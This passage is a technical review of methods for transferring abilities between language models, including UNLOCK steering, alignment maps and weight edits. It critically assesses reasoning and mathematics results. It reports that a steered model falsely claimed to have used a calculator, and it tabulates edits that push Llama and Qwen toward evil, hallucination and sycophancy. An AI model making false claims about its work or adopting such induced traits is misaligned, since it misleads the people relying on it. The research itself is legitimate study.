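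### What makes a transfer likely to work?

Transfer works best within a family. PRISM and the two Gemma studies tested only pairs from the same family, and Wang and colleagues found that their refusal and reasoning adapters were less effective between dissimilar architectures. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues saw a similar loss when they used an affine map to read Llama activations with Ministral. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, but none of these experiments separates the two influences. Kim and Han's results in Mistral show that transfer between families is possible, but the effects are often small. They had trouble with Gemma, though alignment maps can work there, since language vectors moved well between two Gemma models.

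The choice of layers matters, but researchers have no agreed rule for it. Wang and colleagues match layers by relative depth, while Chen and colleagues pick the target layer whose activations correlate best with the source layer's. For Gemma 2, their method paired layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B model, each about four-fifths of the way through. Bello and colleagues also aimed for similar relative depth, but paired layer 20 with layer 20, which is only halfway through the larger model. In PRISM, Bonás and colleagues chose the layers at which harmful calls were easiest to predict, which were layer 26 of 32 in the smaller Llama model and layer 78 of 80 in the larger one.

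Wang and colleagues tried choosing the pair of layers with the smallest fitting error, but the transferred adapters did poorly. This rule almost always selected very early target layers, because early activations are easier to predict.

A small overall error in the map also doesn't guarantee that a direction will work in the new model. In PRISM, the compression kept only 24 per cent of the Qwen direction's squared length, yet that direction had the largest effect when added. The Ministral map was the most accurate of the three, but its direction, which was added at a lower strength, had the smallest effect. As with VERS, the result depends on whether the map preserves the direction being moved. Given the Czech results, it seems worth checking that the calibration texts include the behaviour's language and prompt format.

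The target model must also already be capable of the behaviour. Before the transfer, it could use other languages, refuse requests and reason step by step, and the new vector or adapter made it do these things more often. Invented facts did not transfer, and a direction for mathematics questions did not improve arithmetic.

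## Can reasoning be transferred without training?

Command-V got models to reason before answering, but Wang and colleagues first had to train an adapter in the source model. UNLOCK, the linear-map method from the April 2026 comparison, involves no such training. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it on step-by-step reasoning, which a prompt can also bring out, and on mathematical skill, which usually takes post-training.

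### From two source variants to a steered target

The two variants of the source differ in their prompts for step-by-step reasoning and in their models for mathematics, where a post-trained model and its base model receive the same prompt. Both variants process the same $n$ questions, and the program records the activation at the last token of each prompt in every layer. As with an ordinary steering vector, the direction $v$ for a layer is the average difference between the two sets of activations. A second version subtracts this average from each difference and uses the first principal component of the results, the direction along which they vary most.

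For the alignment map, UNLOCK stacks activations from the source and the target, both without the behaviour, as the rows of two matrices, $X_S$ and $X_T$. A singular value decomposition of each matrix lists its main directions in order of importance. The method keeps the first $k$ of them as the columns of $V_S$ and $V_T$, so that $k$ numbers describe each activation instead of thousands. Least squares then fits a small matrix $M$, with $k$ rows and $k$ columns, between the two short descriptions:

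$$\min_M\ \lVert X_S V_S M - X_T V_T\rVert^2, \qquad \tilde v = V_T\,M^\top V_S^\top\,v$$

In the second formula, $V_S^\top$ reduces the source direction $v$ to $k$ numbers, $M^\top$ translates them, and $V_T$ expands the result to the target's width. Here $k$ is the rank of the map. Any part of $v$ outside the source's $k$ main directions is lost.

Like Command-V, UNLOCK matches layers by relative depth. It adds the translated direction to the activation $h$ in every layer, at the last position in the text, each time the target produces a token:

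$$u = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} + \alpha\frac{\tilde v}{\lVert\tilde v\rVert}, \qquad h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

The new activation differs from the old one only in direction. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, the translated direction is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Then $u$ is (0.7, 0.8), and $h'$ is about (3.29, 3.76), which also has length 5. A strength $\alpha$ of 0.1 turns an activation by at most 6 degrees per layer, and a strength of 0.5 by at most 30. Because the formula divides $\tilde v$ by its length, a small difference between the source variants is added to the target at the same strength as a large one.

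### Step-by-step reasoning, with and without a prompt

The direct prompt doesn't ask for steps, and base models mostly respond to it with just an answer. For a question about someone who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, Qwen1.5 14B answered 180 metres. When a direction from the 7B model was added, it wrote out the multiplication and reached 540.

The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent. UNLOCK always uses the direct prompt, and the post-trained models in the last column use the step-by-step prompt.

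| Target | Source | Direct prompt | UNLOCK | Step-by-step prompt | Post-trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7B | 11.1 | 59.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4B | 85.3 | 92.4 | 89.4 | 81.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13B | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 | 79.4 |
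| Gemma 2 2B | 9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 87.6 |

Most of UNLOCK's gains are large, but asking the model for steps usually works better. In the paper's twelve transfers within model families, the prompt beat UNLOCK on GSM8K nine times. Across GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and SVAMP (short word problems), the prompt did better in 21 of 36 comparisons and UNLOCK in 14, with one tie.

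The UNLOCK experiment is therefore more interesting as a test of whether a direction can carry a prompt's effect to another model, since a model can be made to reason in steps without it. The direction can contain only what changes with the prompt's wording, but some of those changes are irrelevant. For example, the step-by-step prompt ends with the full stop after "Let's think step by step", and the direct prompt ends with the colon after "Answer", so the two recorded activations belong to different tokens.

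Directions also transferred between model families. One from Qwen1.5 14B raised Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K to 60.5 per cent, almost exactly the same as the direction from Gemma 2 2B did. This is unexpected because steering vectors usually transfer much better within a family.

### Why small-to-large transfer often works better

The gap between small-to-large and large-to-small transfer is widest in Gemma 2. Over the three tests, the 9B model gained an average of 44.4 points from the 2B model's direction, while the 2B model gained 1.6 from the 9B model's. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a large model contains a small model's mechanisms as well as others, so the small model's direction can act on mechanisms that the large model already has. A small model may lack the capacity for the kind of reasoning that a large model's direction would trigger.

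The step-by-step prompt produces the same contrast without any source model. It added 48 points in Gemma 2 9B and less than 2 in the 2B model. Across the twelve transfers on GSM8K, the gains from UNLOCK and from the prompt have a correlation of 0.93. Part of that correlation arises because both gains are measured from the same starting score, but the result still seems to depend mostly on what the target model can already do.

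Reversing a transfer changes the target as well as the source, so it can't show which of the two matters. OLMo 2 7B is a better test because it received directions from both a smaller and a larger model. Directions from the smaller model worked much better on GSM8K (63.4 against 36.1 per cent) and about equally well on the other two tests, so a model that reasons better is evidently not always a better source.

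The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5 1.5B gained 32 points on average from the 7B model's direction, but the 7B model gained nothing from the 1.5B model's because it already wrote out its steps with the direct prompt. Small-to-large transfer works best when the large model can reason in steps but doesn't do so unless asked.

### Mathematics: the target against its source

For mathematics, every model received the step-by-step prompt, so UNLOCK could improve scores only by adding something beyond the prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues computed the direction and the map either from 32 questions set aside from each test or from the larger MATH collection for all tests. The 32-question samples usually worked better for transfer from larger to smaller models, and the MATH collection for transfer from smaller to larger ones. For the best-known result, they used MATH to transfer a direction from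 Qwen3 4B to the Qwen3 14B base model. The table compares this result with the scores of both post-trained models, in per cent.

| Test | 14B base | 14B with UNLOCK | 14B post-trained | 4B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval Math | 61.1 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepMind Math | 78.8 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 88.4 |
| Minerva Math | 34.7 | 39.2 | 27.9 | 31.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.0 | 36.3 | 37.8 | 39.8 |

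The steered model beats the post-trained 14B model on three tests, including AGIEval Math, the result the paper emphasises. But the post-trained 4B model, which supplied the direction, scores higher than the steered 14B model on every test except Minerva Math. Anyone who can compute the direction already has that 4B model, and it takes much less compute to run. Proxy tuning also compared unfavourably with its small tuned model on code.

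The post-trained 14B model's scores are also a doubtful basis for comparison. They are lower than the post-trained 4B model's on all four tests, and lower than the 14B base model's on Minerva Math. The team left out the chat format that post-trained models expect and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens. Both choices probably lower the scores of models that have learned to reason at length, so the post-trained 14B model could probably score higher than 67.8 per cent.

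The table gives averages over the four tests for all six small-to-large transfers from instruction-tuned sources, to show how typical this pair is. The directions and maps were computed from MATH.

| Target | Source | Base target | With UNLOCK | Post-trained target | Post-trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 39.8 | 41.1 | 45.1 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.5B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 51.9 | 27.6 |
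| Qwen3 8B | 4B | 44.5 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4B | 50.9 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4B | 27.4 | 29.4 | 59.0 | 45.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3B | 41.9 | 45.1 | 56.0 | 53.4 |

Qwen3 14B is the only steered target that outscores its own post-trained version. In four of the six cases, the post-trained source alone beats the steered target, by more than 16 points for Gemma 3. The Qwen2.5 result is better evidence for the method, because the 1.5B source is far weaker than the 14B target and gained only about 2 points from its own post-training, yet its direction improved the target by nearly 4.

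A much stronger source model helped surprisingly little. When Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the 1.5B model with a 7B mathematics specialist that averages 65.0 per cent, the steered Qwen2.5 14B rose from 44.2 to 47.1. The specialist has considerable mathematical ability that a single direction per layer did not transfer.

### What changes in the answers

In the step-by-step experiments, answers get longer after the transfer, and the longer answers are more often correct. In mathematics, the steered models usually write more before reaching a correct answer, except on Minerva Math. Their wrong answers contain less repeated text, which is a common failure in base models.

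Steered models also begin their responses in fewer ways than base models, concentrating on a few openings such as "To solve the" and "Step 1". Balasubramanian and colleagues interpret this as sharpening, meaning that the model puts more of its probability on lines of reasoning that tend to succeed. Openings would also narrow if the direction merely imposed a familiar template, so the argument for sharpening has to rest on the higher accuracy.

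Formatting explains some of the gain in small models. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B multiplied two matrices correctly before and after the transfer, but gave the answer in the required form only after it. Such differences were rare in models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Published examples show real improvements in reasoning, but they need careful reading. One question asks which row of Pascal's triangle has an average of 51.2. The unsteered model tried rows 10, 11 and 12 and kept going up, away from the answer, while the steered model tried 6, 7, 8 and 9 and found it. Another question asks for a fourth root to the nearest integer. The steered model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave 183.57. The true value is about 183.53, so the rounded answer was right, but the response hardly shows the more coherent reasoning that the paper claims.

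Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured how many directions the differences between source variants occupy. If $p_j$ is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along main direction $j$, the effective number of directions is

$$N = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Two equal shares give $N = 2$. The measured values of $N$ ranged from about 4 to 12, in models whose activations have more than a thousand dimensions. The paper presents this as evidence that an ability occupies only a few dimensions. However, every difference in the step-by-step experiment comes from the same change of wording, so the differences would share a large component whatever that change did to the model. A low $N$ therefore shows only that the differences are alike.

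### Bringing out an ability or adding a new one

These results fit the paper's main interpretation, that UNLOCK brings out abilities the target model already has but cannot add missing ones. Gemma 2 2B gained almost nothing from either the direction or the prompt, though post-training raised its GSM8K score to 60.3 per cent. The interpretation draws on a debate about whether reinforcement learning itself teaches models anything new.

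*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32B base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

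With enough attempts, a model could guess the right number without valid reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the GSM8K problems it solved least often. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. They also found that distillation raised the share of solved problems at every number of attempts, which suggests that a student can learn new reasoning from its teacher.

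Steering experiments support the same conclusion. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), a base model writes the text while a version trained to reason processes the same text. When the two disagree about the next token, a classifier built on the trained model's activations picks one of 5 to 15 vectors to steer the base model, each for a reasoning step such as checking a result or backtracking. Steering only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens closed 76 per cent of the performance gap between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning. Base models performed worse with random vectors of the same length than with no steering.

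For models trained on a teacher's written reasoning, the figure was only 11 per cent. That average seems to include one model that also had reinforcement learning, and the four purely distilled models average about 8 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that they may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models. Their hybrid also requires the trained model to run the whole time, and its steering vectors need training.

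UNLOCK adds the same direction at every token, but the timing of steering matters. When Venhoff and colleagues steered at random positions, a 1.5B model lost the entire gain and a 32B model lost more than half of it. Steering at every token may be one reason why UNLOCK closes only about a third or less of the gap to post-training for four of the six mathematics targets.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem on which every attempt fails, so they gave each model a few worked solutions from a teacher for such problems, ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement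 learning. Across five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved cases became solvable, although 38 previously solved cases became unsolved.

The new solutions originally came from a teacher, so this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who also found that teachers can extend what a model can solve. The starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 16.7 per cent within 256 attempts. Some of the improvement Cai and colleagues measured may come from models learning to cope with the test's format or length limit.

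The elicitation account is plausible for UNLOCK, but the paper doesn't test it directly. Its scores come from a single answer per question. A direct test would require giving the base target hundreds of attempts at the same problems and checking whether it can solve every problem the steered target solves.

### No setting works everywhere

UNLOCK has four settings: the method of combining the differences, the number of questions $n$, the rank $k$ and the strength $\alpha$. Balasubramanian and colleagues used development questions to search for the best settings for each pair of models and each test. For step-by-step reasoning, the best settings ranged from 4 to 1,024 questions, rank 1 to 1,024 and strength 0.05 to 0.5. Averaging the differences worked best in 13 cases and using the principal component in 11. In OLMo 2 7B, good settings lay in small regions surrounded by poor ones.

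At very low ranks, the steered Qwen1.5 14B sometimes wrote a single line of arithmetic instead of a worked solution. At ranks 256 and 512, it answered English questions in Chinese. Both published examples of these Chinese answers are correct, so the map carried over the reasoning along with an unwanted change of language. Yet the same pair of models did best on MATH with 512 questions and rank 512.

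The map's error grew once the rank exceeded about 128, so the paper argues that low-rank maps capture abilities better than the full-rank maps of earlier work. The best-performing settings only partly support this, since OLMo 2 7B made its largest gain, from 10.0 to 63.4 per cent, with a rank of 1,024.

### How much does the source contribute?

Three of the 24 winning settings have a rank of 1. $V_S$ and $V_T$ are then single directions and $M$ is a single number, so the translated vector always points along $V_T$ or exactly the opposite way. For example, if $V_T$ is (0, 0.6, 0.8), every source direction becomes a multiple of (0, 0.6, 0.8). UNLOCK discards the vector's length, so the source affects only its sign in each layer.

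Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on SVAMP rose from 21.0 to 74.3 per cent with this setting. The direction was the 9B model's own main direction on just four questions, so it makes little sense to say the 2B model passed on its reasoning. Low ranks might also explain why directions from Qwen1.5 worked so well in Gemma, but Balasubramanian and colleagues don't give the settings for those runs. They also report no test with a random source direction sent through the same map, which would show how much the source matters in general.

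In *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that requires some training, and compared it with using a random vector. They learned a reasoning vector $v$ in a large model, then trained a matrix $P$ on 200 problems to turn it into a vector $z = Pv$ for a smaller model. On GSM8K and MATH, the method raised the accuracy of base models by 10 to 22 points and barely changed that of an instruction-tuned model. For a 1.5B base model on MATH, accuracy rose from 38.1 to 59.1 per cent with the large model's vector, and to 42.6 per cent with a random vector of the same length.

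That looks like good evidence for the source, but there is a catch. $P$ only ever multiplies one fixed vector, so training can turn any starting vector into any $z$. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of $\eta$, each training step changes $z$ by

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\lVert v\rVert^2\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the smaller model's error. Only the length of $v$ appears here. From a random starting matrix, the reasoning vector and a random vector of equal length should therefore do about equally well. The 16-point difference may come from an optimiser that adjusts its steps in some other way, or from chance, but probably not from knowledge about reasoning in $v$.

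The starting score was also unusually low. Venhoff and colleagues used a different prompt and grader, and the same 1.5B model scored 66.5 and 71.7 per cent without steering on two samples of MATH problems. Both scores are higher than the 59.1 per cent that Qi and colleagues reached with the transferred vector. Much of their gain may come from undoing the effects of an unsuitable prompt or answer format.

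VERS, which transferred shorter reasoning, gives better evidence that a source direction can matter. Vitenko built a direction in a 1.7B model that cut answer length by 30 to 35 per cent in three larger Qwen3 models. A random direction sent through the same maps made answers longer. Directions computed in the 8B and 30B models by subtracting average activations shortened answers by only about 26 per cent. But the transferred direction makes a model reason less, and most of the questions were too easy for the larger models to reveal a loss of ability.

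### The Master Key Hypothesis

Balasubramanian and colleagues generalise their results into the Master Key Hypothesis. It holds that an ability corresponds to a direction in a small part of a model's latent space, that shifting activations along this direction produces the behaviour, and that a linear map can carry the direction to another model. It extends the older ideas that models represent concepts as directions and that different models come to represent the world in similar ways.

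To predict when a transfer will work, they call an ability atomic if a model has it to nearly the same degree before and after post-training. For example, step-by-step reasoning is atomic in Qwen1.5, so it should transfer well there. By this definition, mathematical skill in Qwen3 is not atomic, yet it transferred better than step-by-step reasoning did to Gemma 2 2B. They accept that the definition is incomplete and suggest basing it on how cleanly one can isolate an ability in latent space.

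That change would make the hypothesis hard to refute. A defender could always explain a failed transfer by saying that the source or target lacked the ability, or that nobody found the right settings. In the formal version, suitable directions and maps only "may exist", which no single failure can disprove. Testing the hypothesis requires establishing what the target can do before attempting the transfer, and pass@k with many attempts is an obvious candidate for this.

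Given such a measure, several results would count against the hypothesis. The target might often solve the problems when given many attempts, yet not improve with directions from any capable source. Random source directions might work as well as real ones after the same map and the same search for settings, because the gain would then come from disturbing the target in a helpful way. Or only nonlinear maps might carry an ability between models that both clearly have it. If a steered target solved problems it had never solved in hundreds of attempts, that would refute the claim that UNLOCK only brings out existing abilities, but the hypothesis could still hold because it concerns directions.

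## Does it matter where the change is made?

Task vectors change a model's weights, proxy tuning changes its logits, and steering changes its activations. Some activation changes are equivalent to weight changes, so the three places are less distinct than they sound.

### Constant vectors

Most steps inside a transformer layer have the form $Wx + b$. Here $x$ is the input to the step, $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a bias, a list of numbers that the model adds whatever the input is. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ after such a step gives

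$$(Wx + b) + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v)$$

which is what the model would compute with a different bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to treat steering as one kind of weight change. The equality holds only if the program adds the vector at every token. Contrastive activation addition skips the user's prompt, and a bias can't do that.

According to *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), a constant offset can't be absorbed into the weights at all. That is true of weight matrices, but a bias could absorb the offset. Llama and many similar models have no biases in these steps, so a developer would have to add them to the model's code.

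A vector added after the last layer goes almost straight to the output matrix $W_U$. If one ignores the rescaling in between, the logits become

$$z' = W_U(h_L + \alpha v) = z + \alpha W_U v$$

The shift $\alpha W_U v$ is the same in every context. If it raises the logit of "river" by 2 after "The boat sailed down the", it also does so after "The capital of Australia is". Proxy tuning's offset depends on the text, so it can favour "river" after the first phrase but not the second. Adding a steering vector at a middle layer gives it some of this flexibility, because the remaining layers combine it with the context.

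Changing the logits directly can also produce results that no change to the last activation can. The smaller Olmo 3 computes 100,278 logits from an activation of 4,096 numbers, so changing that activation can move the logits in at most 4,096 independent directions. Proxy tuning's offset can move them in at most as many independent directions as the combined widths of the two small models, but these can include directions that the target's output matrix can't produce.

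### Changes that depend on the input

Changing the matrix $W$ by $\Delta W$ changes its output by $\Delta W x$, which depends on the input $x$. The simplest case is a rank-one change, $\Delta W = v k^\top$, which adds the vector $v$ multiplied by the number $k \cdot x$. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes this as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

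For example, let $v$ be (0, 2) and $k$ be (1, 0). An input of (0.5, 1) gives $k \cdot x = 0.5$, so the edit adds (0, 1). An input of (−0.5, 1) gives −0.5, so the same edit adds (0, −1) and pushes the model in the opposite direction.

| Change | What it adds | Dependence on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector or bias | $\alpha v$ | None |
| Rank-one weight edit | $\alpha(k \cdot x)\,v$ | Strength and sign vary along one fixed direction |
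| General weight change | $\Delta W x$ | Strength and direction vary |
| Proxy tuning | An offset to the logits | Strength and direction vary, through two other models |

Going the other way, only some activation changes fit into the weights. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, point out that a linear step can absorb a change exactly when it is affine, meaning that it turns an activation $h$ into $Mh + c$ for some fixed matrix $M$ and vector $c$. The new weights are then

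$$W_{\text{new}} = MW, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = Mb + c$$

Any change that isn't affine requires extra code at every token. UNLOCK requires it, for example, because its formula divides by the length of the activation. Zhu and Khalili's method steers along the gradient of a quadratic classifier, which gives an affine change. They prove that no more complicated smooth classifier does.

### How much fine-tuning fits into an activation change

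Any fine-tuning amounts to some change in activations, since one can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtract their activations. This is true by definition, but it becomes informative if a simple rule can compute the difference from the original model's activation alone.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to the weights of a model's feed-forward part with small changes to the activation that enters it. In most current models, this part ends by multiplying a list of intermediate numbers $m$ by a matrix $W_d$. The two kinds of change have similar effects, except that changing $W_d$ adds a term $\Delta W_d\,m$ that steering the input doesn't supply. The other effects match only approximately, because one change to the input has to imitate changes to two other matrices at once.

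Steering after the feed-forward part avoids the missing term. Adila and colleagues instead steer the whole residual stream at the end of each layer, because in a Llama model the feed-forward output made up only 40 to 70 per cent of the layer's total output by size.

They then trained a small linear adapter at the end of every layer, with at most 0.04 per cent as many trainable numbers as the model has weights. On six tests of reasoning and mathematics, its average score was within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning for each of four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. It beat LoRA on the two smallest models, but LoRA did better on Qwen3 4B. With one trained constant vector per layer, the average was roughly 1.5 to 5 points below full fine-tuning. Constant vectors therefore recovered much of the benefit, but not on every task; Qwen3 4B lost almost 12 points on ListOps, which involves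 evaluating long nested expressions.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence is local and may not hold for large changes. They also argue that weight changes and activation changes are complementary, and report that training both together beats training either alone by up to 3.8 points. That figure matches a comparison in which the combination scored 88.5 per cent and a small LoRA adapter scored 84.7. A LoRA adapter of about the same size as the combination scored 88.4. The combination beat every alternative in three of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points.

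Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn weight changes into steering vectors. They take a trained LoRA adapter, calculate how fast a layer's activation would change as the adapter is gradually switched on, and average this rate over many prompts to get the steering vector. The vector approximates the adapter's effect well when the activation changes nearly in proportion to the adapter's strength and in much the same way for every prompt.

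In one study, researchers trained adapters for three styles (heavy analogies, bullet points and archaic language) in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 E2B, and tested every combination of styles. The answers showed a requested style 42.6 per cent of the time with steering vectors converted from the adapters, 27.4 per cent with contrastive activation addition, and 78.2 per cent when the adapters themselves were added. The gap between the vectors and the adapters doesn't isolate what the conversion loses, because the vectors acted at one layer and the adapters at all of them. Most of the converted vectors' advantage over other steering methods came from the Qwen model. In Gemma, the best of the other methods almost matched them.

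Kunda and colleagues improved the vectors to 46.4 per cent by training correction matrices for combinations of adapters. For each combination, they add up the changes each adapter makes to the model's log-probabilities, much as proxy tuning does, and train the corrected weights to match the result.

Too strong a change harms the model, wherever it is made. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. With all three methods, the models' preference for the intended behaviour first rose in proportion to the strength of the change and then levelled off. Their ability to answer sensibly was highest near zero strength and declined as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

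### From prompts and steering vectors to weight edits

A task vector can't be made from a prompt, but the activation changes that a prompt causes can be converted into a weight change. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3 1B with and without an instruction and recorded how the instruction changed the attention output at each token. The constant vector that fits these changes with the smallest squared error is their average, which helps to justify the averaging in contrastive activation addition. They also fitted a matrix by least squares, so that the change could depend on the input.

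When both changes were stored in the model and the instruction was removed, the model translated 92.7 per cent of French words correctly, compared with 97.4 per cent when given the instruction. It named 47.6 per cent of capitals correctly, compared with 79.0 per cent with the instruction.

Steer2Edit starts from an ordinary steering vector and decides which parts of the model to change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, give a rank-one edit to the output matrix of individual attention heads and to individual neurons in the feed-forward parts. If $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, one can write their edit as

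$$W_{\text{new}} = W + c\,\hat v \hat v^\top W$$

The edit multiplies the part of the component's output that lies along $\hat v$ by $1 + c$. The method sets $c$ using the cosine similarity between $v$ and the component's output for its average input. Components that usually push towards the behaviour get a positive $c$, those that push against it get a negative $c$, and those with a weak connection to it are not edited. Setting $c$ to −1 would remove the direction from the component's output entirely.

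Sun and colleagues tested refusal of harmful requests in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and shorter reasoning in Qwen3 4B and OpenMath-Nemotron 7B. They report that, at equal performance on unrelated tasks, their edits improved on the best steering method by 17.2 per cent for safety, 9.8 per cent for truthfulness and 12.2 per cent for reasoning length. The edits for safety and truthfulness were mainly to a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over many neurons.

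The steering methods had less chance to do well than Steer2Edit. Sun and colleagues searched 125 combinations of settings for Steer2Edit and then a finer grid, but they applied contrastive activation addition only at a layer one third of the way through the model. In Llama 2 7B that is layer 10, whereas Panickssery and colleagues had found the largest effects at layer 13.

### Training-free task vectors

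Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, also write steering vectors into the weights. Despite the name, these are not differences between two sets of weights. The method takes a steering vector $\bar s$ of length 1 and the average input $\mu$ to a weight matrix, and splits the matrix by singular value decomposition into input directions $v_i$ with strengths $\sigma_i$. The edit is

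$$\Delta W = \alpha\,\bar s\,k^\top, \qquad k = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu \cdot v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i$$

Suppose the input directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 3 and 1, and the average input is (0.5, −0.2). Then $k$ is (3, −1) and $k \cdot \mu$ is 1.7, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the edit adds $0.17\,\bar s$ to the output for an average input. The signs make this number positive. The strengths give the edit the same overall size as the original matrix when $\alpha$ is 1, so the same $\alpha$ works for layers of different scales.

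The main experiments edited the attention output matrices of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A language model rated how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. The table gives the highest score each method reached while its answers stayed reasonably coherent. The last column is for ordinary task vectors, which need fine-tuning.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Task vector |
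|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 | 14 | 27 | 63 | 96 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17 | 62 | 89 | 99 | 95 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 81 | 95 | 90 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 | 9 | 5 | 62 | 74 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11 | 89 | 94 | 100 | 74 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

The new edits barely changed Llama's score on general exam questions and lowered its GSM8K score by at most 3.7 points. Steer2Edit may score low for evil because its formula multiplies a component's existing output, which can't create a tendency that is absent.

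The effects were much smaller outside this benchmark. Adding the hallucination edit to Llama lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.6 to 35.0 per cent, and subtracting it raised accuracy to 39.2 per cent.

Perin and colleagues also asked why the edit works better than the steering vector it comes from. When they applied both at layer 16 with a range of strengths, the edit still produced more of the trait for a given loss on exam questions. The edited matrix adds $\alpha(k \cdot x)\,\bar s$ to its output, and a program that added the same amount while the original model ran would produce the same answers. Storing the change in the weights, which is their explanation, therefore can't be the reason on its own. The advantage is more likely to come from the factor $k \cdot x$, which may be small on exam questions that don't resemble the texts used to compute $\mu$.

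All these conversions take place within one model. To use them for transfer between models, one could translate a steering vector with an alignment map, then write it into the target's weights using the target's own matrices and average inputs.

### Access, strength and reversal

Two changes with the same effect can still differ in who can make them and how easily. Ostermann and colleagues compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on eight criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability, usability and reversibility. They base their ratings on published work and call them indicative.

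Some ratings are based on measurements. Steering gets a plus for specificity partly because it lowered scores on general exam questions by only 2 to 4 per cent. It also gets a plus for reliability on familiar kinds of input, but this is hard to reconcile with Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues' finding that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions. The reversibility ratings are based on argument, because researchers rarely measure reversibility and the answer usually seems obvious.

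Undoing fine-tuning doesn't always require retraining from the base model, although its minus rating is based on that assumption. Anyone who kept the original weights can load them again. Someone who saved only the change can subtract it, and a rank-one edit takes just two vectors per matrix to store. Someone with only the edited weights can't do either.

Steering gives faster and finer control than editing the weights. A server can steer one user's request and leave another's alone, or change the strength in the middle of an answer. Proxy tuning allows the same. An edit merged into the weights affects every request to that copy of the model at the same setting, although the factor $k \cdot x$ still varies with the input. Activation changes are therefore better suited to behaviours that depend on timing, such as the reasoning steps that Venhoff and colleagues triggered at selected tokens.

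The choice of where to make the change often depends first on which parts of the model are accessible. Proxy tuning needs only the target's output scores, while steering needs software that can alter activations as the model runs. Creating a Steer2Edit or training-free edit requires access to both weights and activations, but the edited model runs in ordinary software. Sun and colleagues emphasise this advantage because fast serving systems typically expect a fixed sequence of operations.

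### Combining several changes

Ostermann and colleagues rate the composability of steering as mixed. To support the claim that several steering vectors can be added together, they cite Ilharco and colleagues, who added weight changes rather than steering vectors. They give full fine-tuning a minus for composability because training on one objective after another causes interference, but adding separately trained task vectors can work much better.

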